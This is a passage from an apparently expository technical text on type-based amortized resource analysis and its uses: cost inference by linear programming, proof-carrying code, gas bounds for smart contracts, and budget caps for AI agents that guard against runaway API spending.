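4. The recursive call receives t and y with the potential it requires. It returns z, of type Lˢ(A), and the s free units are still there.
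5. Adding h to the front of z uses those s units, which leaves none.

Suppose a program appends x to y, then appends the result to a third list, z. The elements of x are copied twice and those of y once, so the cost is 2 for each element of x and 1 for each element of y. The types give the same answer. The second append needs a first argument of type L¹(A), so the first append must return a list with 1 unit per element. Setting s to 1 gives it the type

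L²(A) × L¹(A) –0/0→ L¹(A).

The list x therefore carries 2 units per element, y carries 1 and z carries none. If the lists have three, four and five elements, the program uses 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 units. The checker computes this bound without working out the length of the combined list, because the elements keep their potential for the second append as they go through the first.

*Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (Knoth, Polikarpova and colleagues, 2019) uses append to compare two ways of joining three copies of a list l. The slower program joins the first two copies and then appends the third to the result. The three uses of l need 2, 1 and 0 units per element, so the sharing rule requires 3 in all. The faster program joins the last two copies first, so the three uses need 1, 1 and 0 units per element, for a total of 2. Both programs produce the same list, but the slower one does not type-check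 if the type allows only 2 units per element.

### Letting a solver find the numbers

Programmers don't have to supply these annotations. The compiler first works out the ordinary types, then puts an unknown wherever an annotation belongs. For append it starts with

Lᵖ(A) × Lʳ(A) –q/q′→ Lˢ(A).

Each typing rule contributes inequalities between the unknowns. If x is empty, the function returns y, so r ≥ s and q ≥ q′. If x is not empty, there are q + p free units after the program takes it apart and q + p − 1 after the tick. The recursive call uses q of these and returns q′, leaving p − 1 + q′. Adding h to the result takes s, and q′ must be left at the end. This requires p − 1 + q′ ≥ s + q′, which simplifies to

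p ≥ 1 + s.

These inequalities are linear because no unknown is multiplied by another. Standard software can quickly find the smallest values that satisfy them, even for large problems, using linear programming. If the result of append needs no potential, the solver sets p to 1 and the other unknowns to 0. When one append feeds another, the compiler adds the condition that the first must return at least as much potential per element as the second requires. The solver then finds the annotations 2, 1 and 0 for x, y and z.

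The two calls to append needed different types, with s = 1 in one and s = 0 in the other. To allow this, the compiler can analyse the function again for each call. Kahn, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps*, explain that this keeps bounds tight when programs are combined, but the repeated analysis can become slow.

For the queue, let a and b be the units per order on the in-list and the out-list, and let e and d be the free units needed to add an order and to take one. The three basic steps give

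- push: e ≥ 1 + a
- move: a ≥ 1 + b
- pop: d + b ≥ 1.

The solution from the table is a = 1, b = 0, e = 2 and d = 1. Another is a = 2, b = 1, e = 3 and d = 0, in which e covers all the work of moving an order through the queue. Adding the inequalities shows that e + d is at least 3 in every solution, so counting more of the work in advance cannot lower the combined bound for adding and taking an order. If the agent takes fewer orders than it adds, the first solution gives a tighter bound because it doesn't count pops that never happen.

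The solver doesn't have to be trusted, because a separate checker can substitute its numbers into the inequalities and confirm that each one holds, which is much easier than finding the numbers. Hoffmann observes that a completed typing derivation can therefore serve as a certificate, which a developer could ship with the program as proof of its resource use.

### Costs that grow faster than the input

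A fixed number of units per element can't pay for the agent that compares every pair of supplier quotes, because doubling the list from ten quotes to twenty raises the number of comparisons from 45 to 190. For several years, researchers did not know how to extend the method to such programs without losing linear programming. Hoffmann and Hofmann solved the problem by annotating a list with several numbers. In the simplest case, a list of type L^(p₁, p₂)(A) with n elements carries

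p₁ × n + p₂ × n(n − 1)/2

units, plus any potential on the elements. The first number pays for each element and the second for each pair. Further numbers pay for groups of three, four and so on, using the binomial coefficients that also appeared in bounded linear logic.

When a program takes the first element off a list with n + 1 elements, the potential has to be divided between the free units and the n elements that remain. The number of pairs falls by n, because the removed element belonged to one pair with each of the others:

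(n + 1)n/2 = n(n − 1)/2 + n.

The list therefore releases p₁ free units, and its tail has type L^(p₁ + p₂, p₂)(A). No potential is lost. The inequalities remain linear because the new annotations are sums of the old ones. According to Kahn and colleagues, inference for polynomial bounds still reduces to linear programming because of the general version of this equation, Pascal's identity.

The agent that compares quotes takes the first quote off the list, compares it with each of the others, and then repeats the process on the rest. Each comparison uses one unit of potential. The list has type L^(0, 1)(Quote). Taking off the first quote leaves a list of type L^(1, 1)(Quote), which the program uses twice. The sharing rule splits this type into L^(1, 0)(Quote), whose potential covers the comparisons with the first quote, and L^(0, 1)(Quote), which the next round requires. The initial potential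 for n quotes is n(n − 1)/2, or 45 for ten quotes.

Ordinary powers of n would also give linear inequalities, but less accurate bounds. The potential must never be negative, and the simplest way to ensure this is to forbid negative coefficients. In powers of n, the number of pairs is n²/2 − n/2, which has a negative coefficient. The closest permitted bound is therefore n²/2, which gives 50 comparisons for ten quotes instead of 45. Binomial coefficients can express the exact bound with a single coefficient of 1. Hoffmann also shows that they form the largest class of non-negative, non-decreasing polynomials with a property the typing rules need: when a list gets shorter by one element, the potential it releases belongs to the same class.

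Hoffmann and a colleague implemented the analysis in Resource Aware ML, a small programming language. For insertion sort, which sorts a list by inserting its elements one at a time into their correct places, the tool found a bound of

6n² + 6n + 3

evaluation steps, or 663 for ten elements. It took less than 0.04 seconds on a 2010 laptop, and the bound exactly matched the cost that Hoffmann measured on the worst inputs, lists in reverse order. The user has to choose the highest power of n that the tool may consider.

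### What the soundness theorem guarantees

The theorem compares a typing judgement with a precise model of how programs run and what each step costs. Suppose that Γ; q ⊢ e : A; q′ holds and that V gives every variable in Γ a value of the right type. If e produces the value v, needs at least m units to do so and leaves m′ of them unused, then

m ≤ Φ(V : Γ) + q

m − m′ ≤ (Φ(V : Γ) + q) − (Φ(v : A) + q′).

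The first line bounds the program's peak use by the free units and potential it starts with, even if it later returns some of them. The second line bounds the net cost by the fall in potential. For the 60/60 memory step, m and m′ are both 60, and for purchases without refunds, m′ is zero.

The proof goes through the typing rules one at a time and shows that each preserves these inequalities. For sequencing, the amounts left by the first expression cancel against the amounts the second starts with.

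Early versions of the theorem applied only to programs that finish, so they didn't cover an agent stuck in a loop, which might spend without limit. Hoffmann modelled partial runs to extend the theorem to programs that never finish. At every point in a run, the resources used so far have required no more than Φ(V : Γ) + q. If each step takes at least 1 unit of time, a finite bound on time also proves that the program stops. A bound on money doesn't prove this, since a program could loop forever without buying anything.

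The proof holds for any choice of charges, so the same theorem covers memory, time and dollars. The charges are unchecked assumptions, as in any cost model, and the analysis treats a purchase with no tick beside it as free.

For hardware, researchers can derive the charges from the machine. Hoffmann and Jost describe a study of the Renesas M32C/85, a simple processor, in which a separate analysis of the low-level code bounded the clock cycles for each short block of instructions. The type system then combined these figures into a bound for the whole program, which was less than 34 percent above the longest measured running time. A supplier's prices can change after the analysis, so a dollar bound needs either a fixed price list or a check at purchase that the charge does not exceed the tick.

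## How far automatic resource bounds reach

Resource Aware ML, the language that found the exact resource use of insertion sort, has a suite of 39 benchmark programs. *Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming* (Frontull, Meitinger and Moser, 2026) reports that the language fails to find bounds for ten of them. All ten have bounds, but for nine the inequalities have no solution, and for the tenth the solver runs out of time. Since 2010, researchers have extended the method to more kinds of bounds and programs, and have proved some limits on what it can do.

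### Products, exponentials and logarithms

In the polynomial analysis described so far, each list has its own potential. An agent that looks up n products in each of m suppliers' catalogues makes m × n checks, and no sum of separate potentials equals m × n. The sum m² + n² is a safe but loose bound. For 10 suppliers and 100 products, it gives 10,100 checks instead of 1,000. A later version, multivariate analysis, attaches one polynomial to all the variables together, so the polynomial can include terms like m × n. It can also type some programs that the earlier version cannot, as Pham and Hoffmann (2021) point out in *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis*.

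No polynomial covers an agent that tries every combination of suppliers. With n suppliers there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten. *Exponential Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) handles such costs by replacing binomial coefficients with Stirling numbers of the second kind, which count the ways to divide items into a given number of groups. One of them, the number of ways to divide n + 1 items into two groups, is 2ⁿ − 1. When a program takes the first element off a list of n + 1 suppliers, this potential divides as follows:

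2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 = 2 × (2ⁿ − 1) + 1.

The list releases one unit, and the annotation on the remaining n suppliers doubles. Doubling an unknown keeps the inequalities linear, so the same kind of solver can find the numbers.

Logarithms are harder. They describe programs that repeatedly halve their data, such as a search of a balanced tree, which takes about 20 steps for a million items. When a program splits a tree into parts of sizes x and y, log₂(x + y) is not a fixed combination of log₂ x and log₂ y, so the potential doesn't divide exactly. Leutgeb, Moser and Zuleger, in *ATLAS*, get around this with two facts. A larger number has a larger logarithm, and for x and y of at least 1,

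2 + log₂ x + log₂ y ≤ 2 log₂(x + y),

which follows from 4xy ≤ (x + y)². Their tool adds unknown multiples of these facts to the inequalities and lets the solver choose the multiples, which keeps the problem linear.

They tested it on three data structures that reorganize themselves as a program uses them. One was the splay tree, which moves an item to the root after looking it up. A single operation on a splay tree can be slow, but the average over a long sequence stays low. For deleting an item from a tree of size n, ATLAS found an amortized bound of 2.5 log₂ n + 3 function calls, compared with 3 log₂ n + 2 in an earlier, partly automated proof. For a tree of size 1,024, that is 28 calls instead of 32. People still have to choose the general form of the potential. Leutgeb and his colleagues fixed one parameter at a value that an earlier hand analysis had not found to be the best, and they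 admit that they may have been lucky.

### Costs that depend on chance

Some programs have no worst-case bound at all. Ngo, Carbonneaux and Hoffmann (2017), in *Bounded Expectations*, give the example of a trader who buys shares after every change in their price until the price falls to a set minimum. In each round, the price falls by $1 with probability 3/4 and rises by $1 with probability 1/4. It could keep rising, so no number limits the rounds in every possible run. The average number of rounds does have a bound, and a potential function can prove it. Let the potential be 2x when the price is x dollars above the minimum. A round costs 1, and adding the average potential afterwards gives

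1 + ¾ × 2(x − 1) + ¼ × 2(x + 1) = 2x.

The potential therefore covers the round and what is left to do, on average, and the expected number of rounds is at most 2x.

Suppose the trader buys between 0 and 10 shares in each round, with every number equally likely. For a minimum price of m dollars, their tool, Absynth, finds that the expected spending is at most

5x + 10xm + 5x²,

or $230 if the price starts at $12 and the minimum is $10. The derivation takes less than seven seconds. Ngo and his colleagues used Absynth to analyse 39 programs that make random choices, most of them within seconds.

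A limit on average spending restricts how often large overruns happen, but not how much any particular run spends, so a trader with exactly $230 will sometimes run out of money. Since the trader never spends a negative amount, at most one run in ten can cost $2,300 or more, or the average would exceed $230. A company that needs a firm cap on each run would have to add a meter.

### Trees, borrowed data and exceptions

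Programmers also define their own data structures. In *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types*, Grosen, Kahn and Hoffmann (2023) start with a function that picks out certain items from a list and sorts them. Resource Aware ML finds that the function creates at most n² + n list elements, where n counts only the items picked out. Earlier versions of the analysis could not find a bound if the items were in a tree whose nodes could have any number of branches, such as a catalogue with nested categories. For polynomial bounds, they treated even binary trees as flat lists.

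Grosen and her colleagues solved this by basing potential on how often a small pattern occurs in the data. In a list of n elements, the pattern "one element, then another somewhere after it" occurs n(n − 1)/2 times, once for each pair. In a tree, the patterns are small trees. Any data type a programmer defines has its own patterns, and linear inequalities can still describe how taking a structure apart divides its potential.

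Rust programs are hard to analyze because they change data in place. In the usual form of the analysis, the potential per element of a stored list stays the same throughout the list's lifetime. But a helper that borrows a list of orders might use some of its potential, or add orders, before the loan ends. *Automatic Linear Resource Bound Analysis for Rust via Prophecy Potentials* (Lian and Wang, 2025) describes RaRust, a tool that therefore tracks two annotations for each mutable loan. These are the list's current potential and a prophecy, which is an unknown that represents the potential the list will have when its owner gets it back. When the loan ends, the current potential must be at least as large as the prophecy. If an owner lends a list with 3 units per order and the helper uses 1 of them, the solver can set the prophecy to 2, and the owner's code can rely on having 2 units per order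 afterwards.

A program may also borrow one of two lists, depending on a test at run time. If the borrower then adds potential to the list, the analysis can't determine which list received it. Crediting both would create potential from nothing, so RaRust uses an annotation that is safe for each list, whichever one the program borrowed.

RaRust relies on Rust's compiler to check loans and analyses only programs that pass. It inferred bounds for programs that modify lists and trees in place, but it finds only bounds proportional to the size of the data. It also can't analyse `unsafe` code, generic types or closures (functions that capture variables from their surroundings), all of which are common in Rust.

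Exceptions disrupt the analysis differently, by making a program abandon what it was doing and jump to a handler, which may be in another function. The typing rules pass potential from each step to the next, so they must also account for how much is available after a jump. In *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis*, each handler specifies how much potential must be available when an exception reaches it, and any code that raises the exception has to supply that amount.

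One of its examples goes through two lists together, using 1 resource unit per pair, and raises an exception if the second list ends first. The handler uses 1 more unit. Suppose the lists have five and three elements, and the analysis assigns 1 unit to each element of the first. The program uses three units on pairs and has two left when it raises the exception, so the handler can use one of those. The bound is 5, whereas counting the handler as an extra step would give 6.

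The same method covers effect handlers, which can pause a computation, do something else and then resume it. A paused computation may hold potential, and resuming it twice would use that potential twice, so the type system allows a program to resume it only once. The researchers tested their tool on 20 programs that use exceptions or effects, including 14 that no earlier technique could analyse.

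### Why the analysis misses bounds that exist

Sometimes the true bound isn't among the formulas the solver can choose from. Mergesort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, takes a number of steps proportional to n log₂ n. *Implementing Hybrid Resource Analysis in Resource Aware ML 2* (2026) gives it as an example the analysis can't bound tightly, because its formulas don't include logarithms. The next polynomial up is n², which is about a million for 1,024 elements, compared with 10,240 for n log₂ n.

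In other cases Resource Aware ML can express the bound, but the proof depends on a fact that the types don't record. Bubble sort repeatedly goes through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until a pass makes no swaps. For a list of length n, the number of steps is at most proportional to n², which Resource Aware ML can express. The passes eventually stop because each one moves at least one more element to its final position. But the list's type records only its length, which stays the same after each pass, so the type can't be used to prove that the passes stop.

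An agent that tries every combination of suppliers, but only when there are at most ten, has the same problem. It never makes more than 1,023 attempts, but polynomial analysis still rejects it because the type of the supplier list doesn't record that the program has checked its length.

Pham and Hoffmann proved that polynomial analysis can type at least one program for every function computable in polynomial time, and no program for any other function. Programmers could therefore always rewrite a polynomial-time program so that the analysis succeeds. But the proof builds the new program from a known polynomial bound on the old one's running time, which is what the programmer wanted to find. No algorithm can decide for every program whether such a bound exists.

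Their other result, which is more useful to someone writing a program, is that the multivariate analysis succeeds if every part of the program, taken out of context, would run in polynomial time on any input, and the program also meets some restrictions on recursion, reuse of variables and nested lists. The agent with at most ten suppliers breaks the polynomial-time condition, because the part that tries combinations takes exponential time without the length check. Many programs that break one of the restrictions still have types, so the analysis may succeed on a program that doesn't meet all the conditions.

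### Filling the gaps with measurements

When the types can't bound part of a program, a tool can always run that part and measure its resource use, but a bound based on these measurements is too low if the runs miss the input that uses the most resources. Pham, Saad and Hoffmann (2024), in *Robust Resource Bounds with Static Analysis and Bayesian Inference*, limit this risk by measuring only the parts that need it and using types for the rest. Bayesian inference then uses the measurements to calculate a probability distribution over possible bounds, which shows how uncertain the result is. The guarantee is statistical and depends on assumptions about the data, so the program could still exceed the bound.

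Resource decomposition uses different methods to bound different quantities in the same program. The programmer names a quantity that is hard to analyse, such as d, the number of times mergesort halves a list of length n. Type-based analysis then treats d as another input and can prove a bound proportional to n × d. Another method, such as a proof by hand or a formula fitted to measured runs, could bound d by about log₂ n, which makes the combined bound proportional to n log₂ n. The combined bound is sound if both component bounds are. If the formula for d comes from measurements, the combined bound is only as reliable as those measurements.

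Compas, a tool by Frontull and his colleagues, instead covers every input up to a chosen size. One example multiplies each number in a list of length M by each number in a list of length L. Compas treats the numbers as unknowns and splits into cases only where the program branches, so a single case can cover infinitely many lists. It recorded the highest cost for each pair of lengths from 0 to 4, then used linear programming to find the lowest formula of a given form that was never below the recorded costs. This gave M + ML, which is exactly right.

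They call such bounds "empirically sound", meaning that no input within the chosen sizes can exceed them, though larger inputs might. If a supplier added a handling fee from the fifth order onwards, a bound based on lists of up to four orders would not include the fee.

Compas found bounds for all ten programs on which Resource Aware ML failed, taking between two seconds and two and a half minutes for each. The table compares its bounds for five of them with the results of resource decomposition. M and L are input sizes, and O(M²) means "at most some constant times M²".

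| Program | Resource decomposition | Compas |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | O(M²) | 2 + 0.57M + 1.14M² |
| AVL tree (a balanced search tree) | O((M + L) log M) | 3 + 0.64M³ + 1.36M² + ML + 2L |
| Red-black tree (another balanced search tree) | O((M + L) log M) | 3 + M² + ML + 2M + 2L |
| Division by repeated subtraction | None reported | 1 + 2M |
| Mergesort | None reported | 2 + 13.57M log M |

The decomposition results give the right growth rate but not the constant factor, so they can't be compared with a $500 budget. The Compas formulas give definite numbers, but small inputs can lead to the wrong growth rate. For the AVL tree with M and L both 1,000, the Compas formula gives about 642 million, while (M + L) log₂ M is about 20,000.

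### Bounds that come with a proof

Suppose the purchasing agent downloads a routine from a stranger, who promises that it will stay within a memory limit. A digital signature could confirm who wrote the routine, but not that the promise is true. With proof-carrying code, the author sends a proof that the routine stays within the limit, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the routine. Aspinall, Gilmore and colleagues (2005), in *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices*, compare the proof to the solution of a Rubik's cube, which is hard to find but easy to check.

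They were part of Mobile Resource Guarantees, a three-year project funded by the European Commission that applied the idea to memory use on phones, smart cards and other devices. Programmers write in a language called Camelot, whose compiler infers a memory bound with Hofmann and Jost's analysis, then produces bytecode and a proof that the bytecode respects the bound. Because the proof is about the code that will run, a mistake in the compiler can't lead the recipient to accept a false bound.

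One example program converts n pieces of text into numbers and then sorts them. Its inferred type assigns 2 units of potential to each piece of text. One unit covers the memory cell that stores the number, and the other stays with the number until the sorting function copies that number into a new list. The program therefore needs 2n free cells. In *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies*, the program's recipient compares a formula like this with the device's own limit. A phone with 1,000 free cells could accept the program for lists of up to 500 items.

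Once the proof passes, the device doesn't need to monitor the program's memory, and the program needs no extra code to recover from being stopped at a limit. The recipient has to trust the proof checker, the logic behind it and the virtual machine that runs the code, but not the program's author or any certifying authority.

Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues explain in *Mobile Resource Guarantees* that the project's prototype had a large proof checker because each recipient had to run Isabelle/HOL, a full general-purpose theorem prover. They considered this acceptable for fairly powerful computers. The certificates were compact, at 22 to 32 percent of the size of the code.

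A later tool, Pastis, infers polynomial bounds for C programs and writes a proof of each one for Coq to check. Its developers saw linear programming solvers overflow without warning and return bounds that were too low, which Coq would reject. They tested Pastis on functions from about 212,000 lines of C. It found 98 percent of its bounds in under three seconds each, and Coq confirmed most of them. The rest failed mainly because of rounding, such as when a solver returned a tiny fraction where the proof needed exactly zero.

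### Session types and gas bounds in Nomos

The methods described so far bound the resources that one program uses. On a blockchain, programs whose owners may not trust each other exchange money and messages, and sending a message at the wrong time can be as harmful as sending the wrong amount of money. A session type specifies which messages two programs may exchange, and in what order.

Nomos, a language for smart contracts that Das, Balzer and colleagues (2019), in *Resource-Aware Session Types for Digital Contracts*, designed, combines session types with linear assets and amortized analysis. Their main example is an auction. Each session begins with a message from the contract to the bidder, stating whether the auction is still running. What can happen next depends on that message:

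- If the auction is running, the bidder can either send an identity and a payment, or cancel.
- If it has ended, the bidder can either ask for the result or cancel. A winner who asks receives the lot, and a loser gets the bid back.

The compiler rejects a program that tries to bid after the auction ends or collect while the auction is running. Payments and lots are linear values, so the contract can't lose or duplicate them.

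Session types also prevent the kind of attack that took about $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, in 2016. The attacker's program requested a withdrawal and, when it received the money, requested another before the fund had updated its records. In Nomos, a client has to acquire a contract before using it and release it afterwards. A client that tries to acquire the auction again during a session can't proceed.

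Blockchains such as Ethereum measure a contract's computation in units of gas, and whoever sends a transaction pays a fee for the gas it uses. A Nomos session type specifies how much potential the two sides exchange at each point, and one unit of potential can stand for one unit of gas. If every operation in the auction uses 1 unit, a session uses at most 22, so the bidder sends 22 units at the start. A bidder who cancels gets 21 back, and a losing bidder who collects a refund gets 7 back. The compiler calculates these numbers by linear programming.

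Contracts can also store gas for later. Suppose an auction refunds all the losing bidders in one transaction and uses 5 units of gas for each. The gas needed depends on the number of bidders, which nobody knows in advance. If each bidder deposits 5 extra units when bidding, the contract will have enough for the refunds however many people bid. This is the banker's view of amortized cost, with gas in place of coins.

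Das and his colleagues wrote eight contracts in Nomos, including auctions, elections and currencies. Type checking took less than 0.7 milliseconds for each, and inferring the bounds took less than 10 milliseconds. Speed matters because an attacker could otherwise submit contracts designed to take a long time to check. The inferred bounds were tight for most of the contracts.

Ethereum instead meters gas during each transaction. The sender sets a limit, and if the transaction reaches it, the transaction fails and the sender still loses the fee. A bidder who attached 20 units of gas to a session that needed 22 would pay for the 20 units without placing a bid. With the Nomos bound, the bidder knows to send 22, and the soundness theorem guarantees that the session won't run out. The guarantee assumes that the cost model assigns each operation the same amount of gas as the blockchain does. It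 also covers only the quantity of gas, so the 22 units would cost twice as much if the gas price doubled.

Metering has the advantage of working for every contract, including those nobody knows how to analyse, whereas Nomos can't accept a contract without a bound that type-checks.

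## Spending limits for AI agents within one program

The Nomos compiler can calculate a contract's gas use in advance because the contract's code determines what each session does. An AI agent's spending is harder to predict because a language model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Nobody knows at the start how many actions a run will take or what they will cost.

### Recorded overruns

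An agent reconciling anomalies in an accounting ledger at a global financial company ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case, which comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a Google Cloud report on AI security. When the agent met a corrupted entry, its tool for formatting records failed, and it repeatedly tried to correct the entry. It made more than 15,000 calls to paid services and disrupted live transactions, though nobody had attacked it. The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so a limit of $60 per action would not have stopped them.

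*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a slower case from late 2025. Two of the four agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the engineers found out when a $47,000 bill arrived.

Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 software projects for building agents for such cases. The resulting catalog lists 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to April 2026, each with a quotation from the original report. The most severe cost one user about $2,150, far less than in the two cases above.

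The catalog shows that the problem recurs across independently developed projects, but not how common it is. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget settings or complaints about cost, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The search also left out closed-source products and non-English projects. As a check, Khan picked 20 popular agent projects without budget-related search terms and found similar reports in 12 of them, although only one person did the classifying.

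Khan also collected 47 related entries, mostly requests for a budget feature or developers' admissions that their project lacked one. Of all 110 entries, 27 involve agents that keep retrying, 22 involve costs that the operator couldn't see, and 13 involve text that grows as the agent works. In 11, an agent delegates work to several others that spend at the same time. A second reader often disagreed about which group an entry belonged to, so these counts are rough.

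### A budget that a program cannot copy

Khan's Rust library is aimed mainly at mistakes in delegation. Its `Budget` type holds an amount of money, in units of a thousandth of a cent, and has three main operations:

- `spend` takes a budget and an amount, and returns the remaining budget with a receipt.
- `split` takes a budget and returns two smaller ones that add up to it.
- `merge` takes two budgets and returns one that holds their sum.

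Under Rust's ownership rules, each operation consumes the budgets it receives, so an agent that has split its budget between helpers can't also spend from the original. Khan wrote nine small programs that break the library's rules in different ways, and the compiler rejected them all. The library stores amounts as whole numbers that can't be negative, which prevents the fault in early versions of Concordat.

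The library also lets only code that holds a particular capability call the function that creates a budget, and the company keeps a list of the code it trusts with that capability. As with the modules that issue coins in Move, a reviewer still has to check that the trusted code creates the right amount.

### The cap is run-time arithmetic

The types don't reveal what a call to a language model will cost. Providers charge for each token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, in both the prompt and the reply. Nobody knows the exact price until the reply is complete. A program that uses Khan's library therefore handles each call in four steps:

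1. It estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply.
2. It subtracts this estimate from the budget. If the budget is too small, it refuses the call before sending anything.
3. It sends the call.
4. When the provider reports the charge, it returns the difference to the budget.

Let cᵢ be the real cost of call i, and rᵢ the amount that stays subtracted for it. If rᵢ is never less than cᵢ, then for a starting budget B

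c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ B.

The first inequality depends on the estimates and the provider's reports. The types help only with the second, which would fail if two calls subtracted from separate copies of the balance.

Khan compared this method with five existing tools on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly, with spending capped at two cents. Three of the tools limit the number of steps or turns. The other two add up the dollars spent but check the total only after each call returns. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while the Rust library never did.

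Khan also tried the library on Rig, an existing agent framework written in Rust. With a cap of five cents, an agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and spent 4.04 cents before the library blocked the rest. At the average cost so far, the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more tasks. But the library reserved roughly 1.04 cents per task, about 5.6 times the real cost, so the balance was slightly too low to start another.

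### Three helpers and one budget

The types help when several agents spend from one budget at once. A single agent doesn't need them. Khan found that a four-line Python counter with the same estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

To test this, Khan gave a parent agent 60 units and had it start three helpers together. Each helper had to make one call, with an estimated cost of 31 units and an actual cost of 23. In the faulty version, written in Python, a helper checks the balance, makes its call and then records the cost. While it waits for the reply, the other two check the balance, which is still 60 units, so all three make their calls and spend 69 units in total. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the order of the steps.

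The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one helper at a time check the balance and reserve its 31 units. After the first reservation only 29 units remain, so the library refuses the other two helpers. Khan tested locked versions in Python and Rust, and a Rust version that splits the budget equally among the helpers.

| Program | Budget | Helpers that made their call | Total spent | Runs over budget |
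|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

(The locked Rust program used a shorter prompt, which is why it spent only 1 unit.)

Khan then translated the faulty Python program into Rust in three ways. One gave the same budget to two helpers, another cloned it, and the third used the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. A lock keeps spending within the cap just as well, but the Python program will still run if a programmer forgets the lock. Tests may also miss the mistake, because three calls use 69 units and so stay within any budget of 69 or more.

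Khan set the model to give nearly the same reply in all 30 runs, so the runs are not independent pieces of evidence. Khan presents the result as a demonstration of how the race works. In 160 other runs, the replies varied and none went over budget, which is better evidence for the cap.

Splitting a budget can leave every helper with too little to start. With 60 units, each helper's share is 20, which is less than the 31-unit estimate, so the program stays within budget but does no work. If the helpers took turns with a shared budget, two of them could finish, because the first call would leave 37 units after its refund, enough for the second helper to reserve 31.

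A shared pool avoids some of this waste. In a second trial on Rig, four helpers shared a pool of five cents, made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, and spent four cents in total. A lock inside the library protects the total, so the programmer who writes the agent doesn't have to remember to use one. The types prevent a helper from copying or reusing its reservation.

None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalog is written in Rust, and most of the incidents come from Python projects. The projects' developers could add a counter and a lock to their existing code, but would have to rewrite it in Rust to get the compiler's checks.

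### The price of a safe estimate

A safe estimate has to cover the most expensive possible call, so it is too high for most calls. Khan's standard formula, based on the length of the prompt, reserves roughly four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the ratio of reserved to actual cost had a mean of 6.2 and a median of 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates raises the mean. An adaptive estimator lowers the median to 2.11. Counting the prompt's tokens exactly lowers the ratio to 1.0 to 1.1, but adds about one to two seconds to each call.

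High estimates don't increase the bill. If a company pays after use, the reserved money is only a number in the program, but a company that pays in advance may have to keep real money on deposit. In Khan's example, 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of $0.50 would tie up $3,000 a day to cover $500 of actual use.

Reducing the safety margin would free some of this money but could let spending exceed the cap. For Anthropic's models, the library doubles its basic estimate of the prompt's length. In the worst case Khan observed, the actual length was 1.88 times the basic estimate, so the margin was only just large enough.

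### What the cap assumes

The inequality above holds only under conditions that the compiler can't check:

- The estimate is never below the number of prompt tokens that the provider bills.
- The provider keeps each reply within the length limit that the program sets.
- The provider reports at least as much as it charges. (A program that never takes refunds doesn't need this condition.)
- Prices stay the same during the session.

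The budget must also be below 2⁶³ units to avoid an overflow like the one at Cetus. This limit is easy to meet because 2⁶³ units is about $92 trillion.

Reasoning models break the condition on reply length. Before they answer, they generate hidden text to work through the problem. Providers charge for this text, but the limit on the reply doesn't cover it. Suppose a program reserves $0.00015 for a reply of 30 tokens at $5 per million. If the model first generates 3,000 hidden tokens, they cost $0.015, a hundred times as much. Khan therefore excludes reasoning models from the guarantee and recommends the provider's controls on reasoning as the main limit, with the library as a backup. A program can also reserve extra for the hidden text, but Khan found that first attempts at setting this reserve were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

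Usage reports can also be wrong. Khan cites several faults in one project, Pydantic AI, in which usage data was incomplete. If a report leaves out part of the charge, the library returns too much to the budget, and the agent can spend money the provider has already taken. If the program cancels a reply partway, there may be no final report.

Providers can enforce limits on their own servers, where a mistake in the agent's code can't bypass them. Khan recommends provider limits when they are available. But a provider's limit usually applies to a whole account or a single call, so it can't give each agent in a session a separate share or cover spending with other providers.

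The guarantee is incomplete even within the program, because Khan's argument covers only the source code and an abstract model of the budget. It remains a conjecture that the compiled program always behaves the same way, although no run exceeded its cap.

### Checking after each action

The framework in *Agent Contracts* gives each agent a contract that limits its tokens, calls, time and money. An agent with a budget B can issue contracts to k helpers, provided that their shares satisfy

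b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

Khan's `split` follows the same rule, but Ye and Tan enforce it with a monitor that runs alongside the agents. In their test, three agents researched 50 topics, sharing up to 100,000 tokens per topic. The agents' shares never added up to more than the total, but in one case an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

The monitor can count a call's tokens only when the call ends, so it can stop the next call but not the current one. If no call uses more than m tokens, an agent can exceed its share by up to m, and k agents can exceed the total budget by up to k × m. For example, three agents sharing a budget of 100,000 tokens could use 148,000 if each went over its share by 16,000. Ye and Tan's result of "zero conservation violations" is therefore about how the agents divided the budget, not how much they used.

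A program can avoid the overshoot by refusing a call before it runs. In another of Khan's tests with a cap of two cents, the Rust library, Agent Contracts and a locked Python counter all allowed one call and refused the next.

Ye and Tan also report that contracts cut token use by 90 percent. In this experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved also fell, from 60 percent to 52.9 percent, though the difference could be due to chance.

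With a contract, average token use was so far below the 50,000 limit that the limit can rarely have mattered. The savings more likely came from the lower limit on rounds and from prompts that told the agents how much budget was left. Agents can ignore such prompts, and Ye and Tan note that models often exceed a tight budget when only a prompt enforces it.

### Calculating a limit before the run

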